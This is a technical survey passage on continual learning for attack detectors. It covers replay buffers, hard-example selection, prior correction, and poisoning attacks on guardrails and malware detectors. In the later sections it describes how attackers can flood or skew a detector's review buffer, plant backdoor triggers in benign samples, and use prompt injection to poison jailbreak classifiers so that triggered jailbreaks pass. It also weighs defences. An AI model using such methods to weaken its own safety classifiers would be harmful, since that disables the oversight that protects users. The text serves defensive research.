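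Rezaei and Sabokrou (2024), in *Continual Learning*, claim that replay methods tend to memorise particular images. They tested classifiers on images with added noise, blur or fog. With 500 stored CIFAR-100 images, ordinary replay scored 15.0% on normal images and 3.0% on corrupted ones, while their own method scored 29.3% and 14.8%. Accuracy on corrupted images was therefore a fifth of that on normal images for ordinary replay, and about half for their method. It was still about half when they kept their training method but filled the buffer in three other ways, so their choice of stored images doesn't explain the better ratio. Poor accuracy on corrupted images is weak evidence of memorisation, because networks often do badly on blurred images without any replay.

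Repetition can also make models forget what they learned more easily. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) found this in language models trained on worked solutions to reasoning problems. Models trained repeatedly on the same solution to each problem lost an extra 13.1 points during gentle further training. When earlier training texts made up 6.25% of each batch, the extra loss fell to 1.1 points, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Training on eight different correct solutions per problem was also effective. If detectors behave the same way, one that has memorised a jailbreak may forget it soon after the examples leave the window, because they are no longer replayed.

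Developers can vary the training examples more easily when a jailbreak follows a method. In the Sangfor system of Ming and colleagues, a language model derives rewriting rules from at least 30 examples of a new technique, then applies them to plain requests from a pool of more than 100,000, half of them harmful. The guardrail therefore trains on thousands of different requests that use the technique. Ming and colleagues also reproduced three published attack methods that were not used in training. The reported scores imply that the final guardrail caught 86–94% of these attacks, compared with 56–70% for the original. These three test sets contain no benign prompts, so they can't show whether the guardrail also flags harmless requests written in the same style.

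A related problem appeared in adversarial training, which Dai and colleagues used to make image classifiers resist altered images. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) found that long training kept improving results on attacked training images but worsened them on attacked test images, a problem called robust over-fitting. Stopping early helped about as much as the newer training methods of the time. Later work reduced the problem by averaging the model's parameters over training and by adding images from generative models, but researchers still debate its cause. Early stopping remains a sensible precaution if the developer has held-out attacks to show when to stop. These experiments used tiny pixel changes as attacks, so they give little idea of how large the effect would be for jailbreaks or malware.

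### A window half full of attacks

Attacks are 0.1% of the traffic in the running example and 50% of the buffer. A detector is calibrated if its scores match the actual frequencies, so that 70% of the inputs that score 0.7 are attacks. If it is calibrated to the buffer, its scores will be far too high for the traffic. Bayes' rule gives the size of the error:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{attack}\mid x)}{P(\text{benign}\mid x)} = \ln\frac{P(x\mid\text{attack})}{P(x\mid\text{benign})} + \ln\frac{P(\text{attack})}{P(\text{benign})}$$

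The left side is the log-odds that input $x$ is an attack. The last term, which depends only on how common attacks are, is $\ln(0.001/0.999)$, or about −6.9, in the traffic and 0 in the buffer. If the traffic and the buffer differ only in their class proportions, a detector calibrated to the buffer overstates the log-odds of an attack by about 6.9, which makes the odds 999 times too high.

Prior correction subtracts this 6.9 from the detector's log-odds.

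| Score before correction | Score after correction |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 0.009 |
| 0.99 | 0.09 |
| 0.999 | 0.5 |
| 0.9999 | 0.91 |

The correction doesn't change how the detector ranks inputs, so a threshold of 0.5 after correction flags the same inputs as a threshold of 0.999 before it. A developer who sets the threshold by counting false alarms on ordinary traffic doesn't need the correction.

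The correction matters when an admission rule uses the scores. Suppose the rule admits every input with confidence below 0.8. Without the correction, it would admit inputs that score between 0.2 and 0.8, whose true probability of being attacks is between 0.025% and 0.4%. The buffer would fill with inputs that are almost certainly benign.

Mixing ordinary traffic into each batch helps only a little. If a batch contains 50 random inputs from the traffic and 50 from the buffer, attacks still make up about a quarter of it, and the error in the log-odds falls from 6.9 to 5.8.

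### Why prior correction is not enough

Prior correction assumes that the buffer holds typical attacks and typical benign inputs. A review window holds neither, because the admission rule chose them for being hard. Let $s(x, y)$ be the probability that an input $x$ with label $y$ enters the buffer. Then

$$\text{odds in the buffer} = \text{odds in the traffic} \times \frac{s(x, \text{attack})}{s(x, \text{benign})}$$

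If $s$ depends only on the label, the fraction is always 999, so prior correction works. If $s$ also depends on the input, no single number can correct every score.

Suppose role-play prompts are hard for the detector to classify. Each week the traffic contains 2,000 benign role-play prompts and 20 role-play attacks, of which 40 benign prompts and 10 attacks enter the buffer. The remaining places go to 10 benign inputs and 40 attacks that don't involve role-play.

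| Inputs | Attacks in the traffic | Attacks in the buffer | Estimate after prior correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 0.99% | 20% | 0.025% |
| Everything else | 0.08% | 80% | 0.40% |

After the correction, the estimate is about 40 times too low for role-play and about five times too high for everything else. A good detector would still separate attacks from benign inputs within each group, but its base rate for each group would be wrong.

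In principle, a developer could weight each stored example by $1/s(x, y)$ so that it also represents similar inputs that were not stored. Weighting cannot account for the easiest inputs, though, because their $s$ is zero and they never enter the buffer. The detector therefore also needs some ordinary examples, either from an anchor set or from a random sample of recent traffic.

### Hard records in Sangfor's guardrail

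Ming and colleagues tested what happens when the easy examples are missing. Each update of their guardrail starts with a new batch of about 4,000 generated conversations, half of them harmful. The current guardrail judges each record $c$ eight times with some randomness switched on. Let $e(c)$ be the number of wrong verdicts and $\bar{p}(c)$ the average confidence. The record is hard if

$$e(c) \ge 1 \quad \text{or} \quad \bar{p}(c) \le 0.8$$

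A record counts as hard if at least one of its eight verdicts is wrong. The system keeps every hard record and adds a random selection of easy ones. For the label that the guardrail already handles better, it adds one easy record for every two hard ones. For the other label, it adds one for every four.

The two rates differ because the guardrail's errors were mostly of one kind in each case. It missed most harmful gambling requests, so about 1,520 of the 2,080 hard gambling records were harmful, judging by the reported set sizes. With role-play, it flagged too many benign prompts, and about 1,100 of the 1,674 hard records were benign.

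The table compares different selections from the new batch. "Reversed" means that the two rates for easy records are swapped.

| Threat | Records kept | Number | Harmful caught | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | None (original guardrail) | – | 42.58% | 17.79% | 52.42 |
| Gambling | All | 4,000 | 96.92% | 2.01% | 97.32 |
| Gambling | Hard only | 2,080 | 89.92% | 8.77% | 90.06 |
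| Gambling | Hard and some easy, reversed | 2,980 | 96.64% | 8.02% | 94.00 |
| Gambling | Hard and some easy | 2,740 | 98.88% | 1.50% | 98.61 |
| Role-play | None (original guardrail) | – | 97.38% | 66.87% | 84.12 |
| Role-play | All | 4,000 | 97.62% | 1.40% | 98.46 |
| Role-play | Hard only | 1,674 | 89.37% | 3.11% | 89.37 |
| Role-play | Hard and some easy, reversed | 2,368 | 95.32% | 1.40% | 97.26 |
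| Role-play | Hard and some easy | 2,235 | 97.70% | 1.71% | 98.44 |

Updating on hard records alone was much better than not updating, but clearly worse than updating on a mixture. On gambling, it left a false positive rate nearly six times as high as the mixture did. On role-play, it overcorrected, and the guardrail missed 10.6% of the harmful prompts, compared with 2.3% for the mixture.

The role-play F1 of 89.37 is probably a misprint, because it equals the share of harmful prompts caught. The two rates and the size of the test set (1,260 harmful prompts and 643 benign ones) give an F1 of about 93.6. Dropping the easy records would then lower F1 by about five points instead of nine.

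The hard-only sets were about a quarter smaller than the mixtures, so part of the loss may come from having less data. On gambling, the reversed mixture had more records than the normal mixture but still produced a false positive rate of 8.02%, so extra data alone didn't prevent the false alarms. It did restore most of the lost detection there, and on role-play its F1 came within 1.2 points of the normal mixture's. Almost any additional records might have produced those gains. Comparing the hard-only set with a random selection of the same size would have been a better test.

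Keeping the whole batch worked about as well as the mixture, so dropping some easy records mainly saves computation. The training set also kept data from earlier rounds, along with about 200,000 original records. A detector trained only on a review window would lack this protection, and the damage could be greater.

Sangfor sells the guardrail, and its employees co-wrote the paper. Most of the test cases come from the company's traffic, the gambling set has only 756 cases, and the paper reports a single result for each selection. Ming and colleagues have released the test sets, so other researchers can at least try their own detectors on them.

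Another of their results suggests that concentrating on known mistakes can make a guardrail worse on threats it has not yet trained on. In the role-play round, they added a stage of reinforcement learning on all the accumulated data, giving the most weight to records that the guardrail still got wrong. F1 rose by 1.4 to 5.0 points on the five threats the guardrail had trained on, but fell from 73.2 to 68.7 on harmful requests disguised as mathematics, which it had not yet trained on.

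### Borderline cases without the outliers

Storing hard examples can improve results if the rule leaves out the hopeless ones. Adaptive Contrastive Replay, the method of Rezaei and Sabokrou, distinguishes borderline images from outliers by watching the network learn. Its confidence in the correct label goes up and down for a borderline image and stays low for an outlier. The method measures this variation over the first $E$ passes through the data, with $E = 5$:

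$$\sigma^2(x, y) = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\left(p_y^{(e)}(x) - \bar{p}_y(x)\right)^2$$

Here $p_y^{(e)}(x)$ is the probability of the correct label during pass $e$, and $\bar{p}_y(x)$ is its average. The method stores the images with the highest variation and gives each class and each task equal space. The table compares this rule with three others on CIFAR-100, all using the same training method and 500 stored images.

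| Images stored | Accuracy | Average forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Reservoir sample | 23.3% | 58.2 points |
| Random, balanced | 26.2% | 32.5 points |
| Lowest confidence, balanced | 14.2% | 65.5 points |
| Highest variation, balanced | 29.3% | 41.8 points |

Storing the images with the lowest confidence was far worse than storing random ones. Hurtado and colleagues found the same with the highest-loss images. Storing borderline images gave the best accuracy, but the network forgot more than it did with a balanced random buffer. It must have learned the new classes well enough to make up for the extra forgetting, so storing borderline images favours plasticity. The test used 100 image classes that arrived in groups, which is very different from a detector with two labels and changing attacks.

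A review window could use the same signal if each update recorded the detector's confidence every time it used a stored case. An analyst could then review the cases on which confidence stays low, since a new kind of attack may also take many passes to learn.

### Benign look-alikes

A detector trained only on new attacks, as AdaptiveGuard was in its adaptation tests, may learn to flag anything in an unusual format. *ShellForge* (Ding, 2026) examined this problem in a detector of webshells, scripts that attackers install on a web server to control it. Attackers obfuscate these scripts, making the code hard to read, but software companies also obfuscate harmless code to protect their licences.

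ShellForge trains a detector and a generator of webshells against each other:

1. The generator writes new webshells, and the current detector scores them.
2. Those that the detector misses join its training data as attacks.
3. A language model rewrites each missed webshell to remove the harmful behaviour but keep the obfuscation. A second model checks the result.
4. The harmless versions join the training data as benign examples.
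5. The detector trains on the enlarged set, and the generator learns from which of its webshells got through.

By the end, the process had added 1,138 webshells and 1,090 harmless versions to a public dataset of about 11,000 scripts. This training set grows without eviction, but like a review window it collects the detector's mistakes.

When trained without the harmless versions, the detector wrongly flagged 86.24% of 1,090 obfuscated but harmless scripts, compared with 2.02% when trained with them. Adding them lowered F1 on the standard test from 99.30% to 98.05%, which seems a small drop. Ding describes the 1,090 scripts as held out from training, but exactly the same number were collected for training. If they are the same scripts, the 2.02% partly measures memorisation. The paper also reports 98.05% as the result on a different test set, so the effect on ordinary code is uncertain.

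The 86% is still a good reason not to train only on new attacks. Ming and colleagues include benign look-alikes in every batch. For a new jailbreak technique, most of the benign examples are ordinary safe requests in the new style, and 20–30% are deliberately close to harmful ones. For a new kind of harmful content, all of the benign examples are close to harmful ones. In one gambling pair, the harmful request is about which staking system is more scientific for a dice game, and the benign one is about how banks can detect illegal flows of money. The study didn't test a version without these look-alikes, so it doesn't show how much they contribute.

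A review window collects some benign look-alikes because it stores false alarms as well as missed attacks, but it can only store them after the detector has wrongly flagged them. When a new attack format appears, the developer may have to write benign examples that resemble it before any user sends one.

### Specialising in one attacker

A detector can also learn the habits of whichever attacker it trains against. Tian and Rizoiu (2026) studied this in *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, using detectors of influence operations, in which states run social media accounts that pose as ordinary users. The detector reads an account's posts in order and, after each one, can flag the account, pass it as genuine or wait for more posts.

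The study's simulated attackers choose the emotion, type and timing of each post, and a language model writes the text. Some attackers start by copying the behaviour of real Twitter campaigns. Others first learn to attract reactions or to evade a fixed detector. The attacker and detector then take turns training. The detector also replays random batches from earlier rounds so that it doesn't forget tactics the attacker has stopped using. These batches come from a general replay store with no eviction, rather than a review window.

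To test the finished detectors, Tian and Rizoiu stopped updating them and trained new attackers to get past each one. The table shows the share of these attackers that each detector missed.

| Detector's training | Attackers that began as evaders | Attackers that began as copies | Attackers that began as attention-seekers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real past campaigns only | 81% | 78% | 52% |
| Evaders only | 31% | 64% | 41% |
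| Ten kinds of attacker, random order | 34% | 37% | 26% |
| Ten kinds of attacker, easiest first | 22% | 23% | 18% |

The detector trained against evaders missed twice as many copies as evaders. This gap existed before the new attackers adapted, when the detector missed 19% of the evaders, 33% of the copies and 24% of the attention-seekers. Replay didn't prevent the specialisation, probably because every stored batch came from an earlier version of the same attacker.

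The narrow training still helped against all three kinds, compared with training on past campaigns alone. On real campaigns, F1 fell from 0.76 to 0.70 for later campaigns by states in the training data, but rose from 0.62 to 0.67 for campaigns by states the detector had never seen. Training against all ten kinds, easiest first, raised the two scores to 0.86 and 0.81.

That version also concentrated on hard cases, because it trained most often against the attackers it was missing most, but it began with easier attackers and kept training against them. When Tian and Rizoiu reversed the order, starting with the hardest, F1 against evaders was 0.63, compared with 0.78 for easiest first and 0.69 for the detector trained on evaders alone. Training against varied attackers therefore isn't enough if the order is bad.

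The new attackers came from the same simulator as the old ones and chose from the same options, so the test doesn't cover an attacker with entirely different methods. The detectors also wrongly flagged 10–13% of genuine accounts. These accounts were harder than average to classify because they matched the campaigns in topic and activity, but a 10% rate would mean 9,990 false alarms a week in the running example.

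A review window is especially prone to this kind of specialisation. If one campaign supplies most of the hard attacks for ten weeks, nearly all of the 500 attacks in the buffer will come from that campaign. Quotas for each campaign would leave room for attacks from others but, like quotas for attack families, they need labels.

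## Poisoning through samples an attacker submits

Anyone who can send a detector an input can try to influence its next update. For example, a chatbot user can send prompts, and anyone can upload files to the platforms where security companies collect malware. Such an attacker can only submit inputs and hope that they meet the buffer's admission rule. They can't open the buffer, edit a label or choose which stored cases the program replays.

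The attacker may want the detector to classify a later attack as benign, or to block benign traffic, such as a competitor's or a critic's. They may also want to push older attacks out of the buffer so that the detector forgets them.

All of these differ from evasion, in which an attacker alters an attack until it gets past the current detector. According to *Trident* (2026), a paper on malware detection, malware developers often send early versions to public scanners such as VirusTotal, study the results and change the code until nothing detects it. Their uploads can end up in the training data of detectors that learn from samples sent to these scanners, though this isn't evidence that the developers intend to poison anything.

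### The attacker's share of admissions

Suppose an attacker submits $a$ inputs a week and everyone else submits $b$. Let $q_a$ be the probability that the admission rule takes one of the attacker's inputs, and $q_b$ the probability that it takes one of the others. On average the attacker contributes $a\,q_a$ new cases and everyone else $b\,q_b$, so the attacker's share of admissions is

$$\frac{a\,q_a}{a\,q_a + b\,q_b}$$

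In the running example, 100 of 100,000 ordinary inputs enter the buffer each week, so $q_b$ is 0.001. If an attacker sends 100 inputs a week and all of them are hard enough to enter, they make up 0.1% of the traffic but 100/(100 + 100), or 50%, of the cases added to the buffer. The buffer then takes in 200 cases a week, so under oldest out each case stays for five weeks instead of ten.

| Attacker's inputs per week, all admitted | Share of traffic | Share of admissions | Weeks each case stays |
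|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 10 |
| 5 | 0.005% | 4.8% | 9.5 |
| 25 | 0.025% | 20% | 8 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 50% | 5 |
| 900 | 0.9% | 90% | 1 |

The attacker's advantage comes from the ratio $q_a/q_b$, which is 1,000 here. If the buffer admitted inputs at random, the ratio would be 1 and the attacker's share of the buffer would equal their share of the traffic. A more selective admission rule gives a larger advantage to an attacker who can satisfy it.

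The attacker's share of the buffer also determines the attacker's share of replay. If the attacker supplies half the buffer, a genuine case is used about 50 times before it leaves, instead of 100.

In practice $q_a$ will be below 1. The attacker needs inputs that the detector gets wrong or is unsure about. A user who can see which prompts the system blocks can find some such inputs by trial and error, but usually can't see which prompts enter the buffer. If only one in ten gets in, the attacker has to send 1,000 inputs for the same effect, which is still only 1% of the traffic. The attacker may also have to find new hard inputs after each update, but between updates a hundred variants of one hard input can all enter the buffer.

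Some systems take a fixed number of cases, usually because a person has to examine each one. If the running example took exactly 100 cases a week, an attacker could not shorten the ten weeks that each case stays. Instead, the attacker's inputs would compete with genuine ones for the 100 places. If each side supplied 100 hard inputs and the system chose among them at random, about 50 genuine cases would get in. If the system chose the hardest inputs first and the attacker's were all harder, no genuine cases would get in.

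### What correct labels leave open

If a reliable analyst labels every case in the buffer, an attacker can't get an attack stored as benign, but they still influence which correctly labelled examples the detector trains on.

An attacker can use this influence to displace old samples by flooding the buffer. To bring back an old jailbreak, the attacker sends many other attacks that are hard for the detector to classify. The analyst correctly labels them all as attacks, and they push the old jailbreak out of the buffer. In the retrograde malware attack described earlier, the attacker waits for the detector to forget an old strain, and flooding makes that happen sooner.

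How well the buffer resists poisoning depends on its eviction rule. Suppose the buffer has processed 5,000 cases by the end of week 50, and an attacker then gets 1,000 more past the admission rule in one burst.

| Eviction rule | Share of the existing cases that survive |
|---|---|
| Oldest out | 0% |
| Store every new case and delete a random one | 37% |
| Reservoir sampling | 83% |

The reservoir does best because, after seeing so many cases, it stores few of the new ones. Class quotas can make flooding easier. If half the places are reserved for attacks and each new attack replaces the oldest, admitting 500 attacks removes every attack stored before them. Later updates then no longer protect what the detector learned from the removed attacks, though it doesn't forget them at once.

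The other use is skew, in which the attacker makes the buffer unrepresentative of the traffic. Suppose a company's customers send 200 benign prompts a week in a certain report template. The detector easily recognizes them as benign, so none of them enter the buffer. An attacker then writes 50 hard attacks a week in the same template. The buffer takes in 150 cases a week, and after some weeks a third of it, about 333 cases, is attacks in that template. All the buffer's prompts in the template are attacks, compared with 20% in the traffic. Even though every label is correct, the detector may learn that the template is a sign of an attack and start to block the customers' prompts.

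An attacker can also use skew in the other direction, by sending benign inputs that carry a chosen pattern. The analyst correctly labels them benign. If the detector learns to treat the pattern as a sign of safety, it has a backdoor that the attacker can trigger by adding the pattern to a real attack.

A review window should correct the first kind of skew more easily than the second, because blocked customers complain and their prompts then enter the buffer as benign hard cases. Nobody complains about a missed attack that carries the trigger, so it will probably never enter the buffer, for the reasons given earlier about confident misses.

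Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023), in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, acknowledge this risk in their own system, which uses active learning, meaning that a program selects the examples that people label. An attacker could submit apps designed to be selected, let the analysts label them correctly, and slowly shift the boundary between malware and benign apps. Chen and colleagues say that all published active learning methods share this risk and that defending against it is an open problem. *Combating Concept Drift with Explanatory Detection and Adaptation for Android Malware Classification* (2024), however, cites studies in which active learning helped to protect malware classifiers from poisoning. Both claims can be true because human labeling can keep mislabeled samples out of the training data, but an attacker can still get correctly labeled samples in by designing them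 to be selected.

### How a finite window changes the effort

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how much an attacker must submit to poison a very simple detector of network attacks. The detector learns only what normal traffic looks like. It averages the $n$ points in its window to find their centre $c$, and it flags an input $x$ if

$$\lVert x - c \rVert > r, \qquad c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i$$

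Any input within the radius $r$ joins the window and moves the centre. To drag the centre towards an attack that lies outside the radius, the attacker sends points that the detector accepts. The best point to send is always exactly $r$ from the centre, in the direction of the attack. Kloft and Laskov assume the worst case, in which the attacker knows the detector and all its data at every moment. They measure the attacker's progress by the displacement $D$, the distance the centre has moved towards the attack, in units of the radius.

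If the detector keeps every point, each new one counts for less. The $k$th attack point is one of $n + k$, so it moves the centre by about $1/(n+k)$. Adding up the steps gives

$$D_i \le \ln\left(1 + \frac{i}{n}\right), \qquad \text{so} \qquad i \ge n\,(e^{D} - 1)$$

The number of points the attacker needs therefore grows exponentially with the distance. If the window always holds $n$ points, every attack point moves the centre by $1/n$, however many came before it:

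$$D_i = \frac{i}{n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad i = nD$$

The attacker's effort now grows only in proportion to the distance. Kloft and Laskov prove this for a rule that removes the window's average, and show that it holds on average for a rule that deletes a random point. They argue that deleting the oldest point is no safer, because the attacker's moves don't affect which point is deleted. They also tried deleting the point closest to the new one, which might be expected to keep the window varied. In simulations, the attacker still made linear progress. The rule slowed the attack when the data had few dimensions, but with many dimensions it was even less secure than removing the average.

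For a window of 1,000 points, the formulas give these numbers.

| Distance to cover, in radii | Attack points with unlimited memory | Attack points with a fixed window |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 197 | 180 |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 19,086 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 147,413 | 5,000 |

The first row is the realistic one, because Kloft and Laskov recorded real web requests and found that 20 kinds of web exploit lay between 0.06 and 0.18 radii outside the radius. At those distances unlimited memory hardly helps, because the exponential curve is still almost straight. In an experiment with 250 training requests, the attacker needed at most 35% as many points as the window held, against the rule that deletes the closest point.

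A cap on the attacker's share is much more effective. Suppose the attacker supplies a share $\nu$ of the new points and genuine traffic supplies the rest. On average, each new point pushes the centre forward by $\nu/n$, while the genuine points pull it back by $(1-\nu)D/n$. The two forces balance when

$$D = \frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

On average, the attacker can't move the centre further than this, however long they continue. The limit is 0.053 radii for a share of 5%, 0.18 radii for 15% and a full radius for 50%. The window size doesn't appear in the formula because it affects only how fast the centre moves. For the 20 exploits, an attacker would need a share of between 5.5% and 15.2%. In a simulation with one exploit for which the formula predicted 15.2%, the attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%.

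A moving centre also leaves some genuine requests outside the radius. The detector rejects them, so they no longer pull the centre back, and the attack speeds up. Kloft and Laskov therefore propose to stop the updates and reload a safe version if the false positive rate exceeds a limit $\alpha$. The maximum average displacement is then

$$\frac{\nu + \alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}$$

With a 5% share and a limit of 0.5%, this is 0.058 radii, only slightly more than the 0.053 without rejected requests. They suggest collecting the new data for a period such as 24 hours before the detector learns from it, so that the false positive rate can be measured reliably.

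These numbers don't carry over to a review window. The centroid detector learns from inputs that look normal, whereas a review window stores inputs that are hard for its detector, and a neural network can change in far more complicated ways than a centre can. The useful lesson is that a cap on the attacker's share can limit the damage permanently, while a larger buffer only slows it down, but the cap has to apply to admissions. Kloft and Laskov thought that supplying 5–20% of a busy website's traffic would be very expensive, whereas supplying 15% of the admissions in the running example takes about 18 inputs a week.

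### Early attacks that cause forgetting

Two studies of image classifiers showed that an attacker can make a model forget a chosen earlier task by altering the training data for a later one. Both mainly attacked methods designed to prevent forgetting, and neither study's defence replayed stored examples.

In *Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2022) attacked EWC and synaptic intelligence, two of the weight penalties described earlier. The classifiers learned five tasks, each using the same set of handwritten digits with the pixels in a different order. The attack added limited noise to the images of the fifth task and left their labels unchanged. A second network learned to generate noise that would reduce accuracy on the first task while preserving it on the others. The table shows the final accuracy on the first task.

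| Method | Clean data | Random noise | Poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 90% | 87% | 60% |
| Synaptic intelligence | 91% | 92% | 52% |

Accuracy on the other four tasks fell by at most 2.4 points, so a developer who checked only the newest task would not have noticed the attack. The results were less clear when the tasks were different pairs of digits. Under EWC, accuracy on the first task was only 43% without the attack, and the attack lowered it to 38%.

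This attacker had far more access than someone who submits samples. They could alter every training image for the new task, and they had the current classifier and the data from all earlier tasks.

Liu and Ditzler (2023), in *PACOL*, poisoned only 1–5% of the training data for the last two of five tasks. Their baseline, label flipping, inserts images from the first task with wrong labels. PACOL imitates the effect without wrong labels. It slightly alters an image $x$ from the current task, with its correct label $y$, until its gradient is close to that of a mislabelled old image:

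$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell(x_{\text{altered}}, y) \approx \nabla_\theta\, \ell(x_{\text{old}}, y_{\text{wrong}})$$

A training step on the altered image then raises the loss on the old task, much as a step on the mislabelled image would. Liu and Ditzler attacked EWC, a variant of EWC, synaptic intelligence and deep generative replay. Deep generative replay trains a second network to imitate old images and replays the imitations. The table shows the method's accuracy on the first task.

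| Images | Clean | PACOL, 1% | PACOL, 5% | Wrong labels, 1% | Wrong labels, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of handwritten digits | 87.1% | 71.9% | 65.7% | 22.9% | 4.3% |
| Rotated digits | 93.3% | 87.3% | 83.4% | 49.6% | 16.5% |
| Pairs of house-number digits | 71.0% | 68.8% | 59.8% | 35.5% | 14.7% |

In these tests, correct labels prevented most of the damage, but not all of it. On pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, poisoning 1% of the data with either attack lowered accuracy from 78.3% to 76.9%.

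The PACOL figures in the table are for an attacker who can see the model's parameters. An attacker who knew neither the parameters nor the network's design, but had some similar images from the first task, did about as well on the pairs of handwritten digits, where 1% poison left accuracy at 72.5%. Keeping the model secret may therefore offer little protection. Replaying real old examples from a buffer might offer more, because it directly counters the rise in their loss, but these experiments didn't include such a buffer.

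### Poisoning detectors that retrain on new cases

Recent studies attack systems that are much more like a review window. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studies Rapid Response, a 2024 framework that keeps improving jailbreak classifiers with new cases. The paper reports that production systems use the framework, including the AI company Anthropic's safeguards for its ASL-3 safety level. The attacker inserts poisoned examples through prompt injection, hiding instructions in text that a language model will process. The attacker can change only the jailbreak examples, not the benign data or the labels.

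With 1% of the training data poisoned, the attack could make a classifier flag up to 100% of harmless prompts that had a chosen feature, such as a subject, a keyword or a type of formatting. A second version made the classifier miss up to 96% of jailbreaks that contained a trigger, including kinds the defender had trained it to catch. The second result is more surprising because all the poisoned examples were in the jailbreak class, and one would expect training on them to make the classifier flag more prompts.

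Any system in which a language model turns submitted examples into training data may have a similar weakness. At Sangfor, for instance, an attacker who supplied a few of the examples used to create a set of rewriting rules could affect much of the new batch, though the people who confirm each threat might notice.

Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, tested poisoning through the selection step itself. A drift detector ranks new files by how unlike the training data they are. People inspect the highest-ranked files, usually 500 of them, and the most unusual files join the next training set. The attack proceeds as follows:

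1. The attacker knows 10% of the initial training data and trains a substitute for the defender's model on it.
2. Using the substitute, the attacker finds a pattern of harmless changes that makes malware look benign.
3. The attacker adds the same pattern to benign files and submits them. The defender labels them correctly as benign.
4. The files that look most unusual enter the training set, and the defender retrains the classifier from scratch.
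5. The attacker adds the pattern to malware.

On Bodmas, a collection of Windows files, 87–100% of malware with the pattern evaded the classifier after 100 poisoned files had entered a training set of about 35,000. But the poisoning may have contributed nothing, because the same pattern got 96–100% of the malware past a classifier that had never been poisoned.

Smaller changes to the files allow a better comparison of poisoned and unpoisoned classifiers. On Android apps, a pattern limited to 50 features got 71–72% of malware past the unpoisoned classifier and 87–88% past one trained on 4,000 poisoned apps. Poisoning therefore added about 15 percentage points, but it required poisoning roughly 5% of the training data. On Windows files, with the smallest pattern and 1,000 poisoned files, the effect ranged from eight points more evasion to five points less, depending on the attacker's substitute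 model.

The experiment also favoured the attacker because every file added in the update was poisoned, so the attacker's share of admissions in the formula above was 100%.

When Yang, Lie and Papernot counted an attack as successful only if the malware also escaped human inspection, more poison sometimes made the attack less successful. One type of drift detector compresses each file into a short list of numbers and learns to reconstruct the file from it. To reconstruct many poisoned files, the detector had to tell them apart, but the area near the centre of the benign class had too little room for this. It therefore moved files with the pattern further out, which made malware with the pattern look unusual too.

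This attacker's poisoned benign files must look unusual to enter the training set, but the later malware must look ordinary to avoid inspection. These needs conflict because both carry the same pattern. A review window creates a similar conflict if people check the cases that fall within it.

Attackers may also be able to influence labels without access to the defender's system. Many developers of Android malware detectors take their labels from the combined verdicts of antivirus programs. *Trust Under Siege* (2025) shows that an attacker can manipulate those verdicts and so poison detectors trained on them. It describes checking the verdicts by hand as practically infeasible at such volumes. These labels come from outside, as a review window needs, but the attacker can still influence them.

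### Defences at admission

Each common defence at admission addresses only some of these attacks.

| Defence | Attack it answers | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Quotas per source | One sender filling the buffer | Many accounts under one attacker's control |
| Removal of near-duplicates | A flood of variants of one hard input | Inputs with real differences |
| Delayed admission | Sudden bursts, and labels that later change | A slow and steady supply |
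| Trusted labels | Attacks stored as benign, and benign inputs stored as attacks | Displacement and skew |
| Outlier filters | Crude poison that looks unlike its class | Poison designed to look ordinary |

A quota per source implements Kloft and Laskov's cap. It should count admissions, since a limit on submissions would barely affect an attacker who needs only 100 a week. If each account in the running example can contribute at most two cases a week, an attacker needs 50 accounts to supply half of the admissions, instead of one. The harder it is to open an account, the more protection the quota gives. It is weak on a free service with anonymous users, and it fails when cases arrive through a shared feed that doesn't identify the sender. A quota also delays learning when a single honest source, such as a large customer, is the first to report a new attack.

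Removing near-duplicates limits how much of the buffer an attacker can fill with variants sent between two updates. Suppose the buffer holds 200 inputs, and 100 of them are an attacker's variants of five originals. Keeping one variant of each original cuts the attacker's share from 50% to 4.8%. However, real outbreaks also produce near-duplicates, and a detector learns an attack better from several examples with different surroundings. Keeping a few from each group would be a reasonable compromise.

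An attacker can target the grouping itself. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) describes an earlier attack on Malheur, a program that sorts malware into clusters. Adding 5% specially made samples caused Malheur to merge all 40 clusters into one. If a buffer kept a fixed number of cases per cluster, such an attack would leave it with very few cases. A language model can also reword a prompt many times, so comparing the text alone will miss many variants.

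Delayed admission gives the developer time to look at a period's cases together. Fifty similar prompts from new accounts may look innocent one at a time but suspicious as a group. The delay also gives antivirus verdicts time to settle and provides the data for the false positive check that Kloft and Laskov recommend. On its own, it doesn't change anybody's share of the buffer, because the same cases enter later unless someone finds a reason to reject them. With weekly updates, an extra week in quarantine also means the detector learns a new attack a week later.

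Trusted labels are probably the most valuable of the five, judging by the gap between PACOL and label flipping, but an attacker can overload the analysts who provide them. If analysts can label only 100 cases a week and a flood raises the number of hard cases from 100 to 200, they will either leave half of them unlabelled or check each one less carefully. Labelling therefore works best after quotas and the removal of near-duplicates have reduced the flood.

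An anchor set limits the effect of poisoned cases in the buffer. If half of each training batch comes from the anchor set and the attacker supplies half of the buffer, the attacker's cases make up a quarter of the batch. The anchor set also needs benign examples in many formats, or it won't counter the skew in the report-template example.

### Outlier filters and new attacks

An outlier filter discards examples that lie far from others with the same label. This makes sense when new training data should resemble existing data, but a review window exists to collect inputs that don't. For example, a filter with the same threshold as AdaptiveGuard's distance trigger would have discarded nearly all the jailbreaks in that system's test. Filters that compare an example's label with its neighbours' labels have the same problem, as noted earlier.

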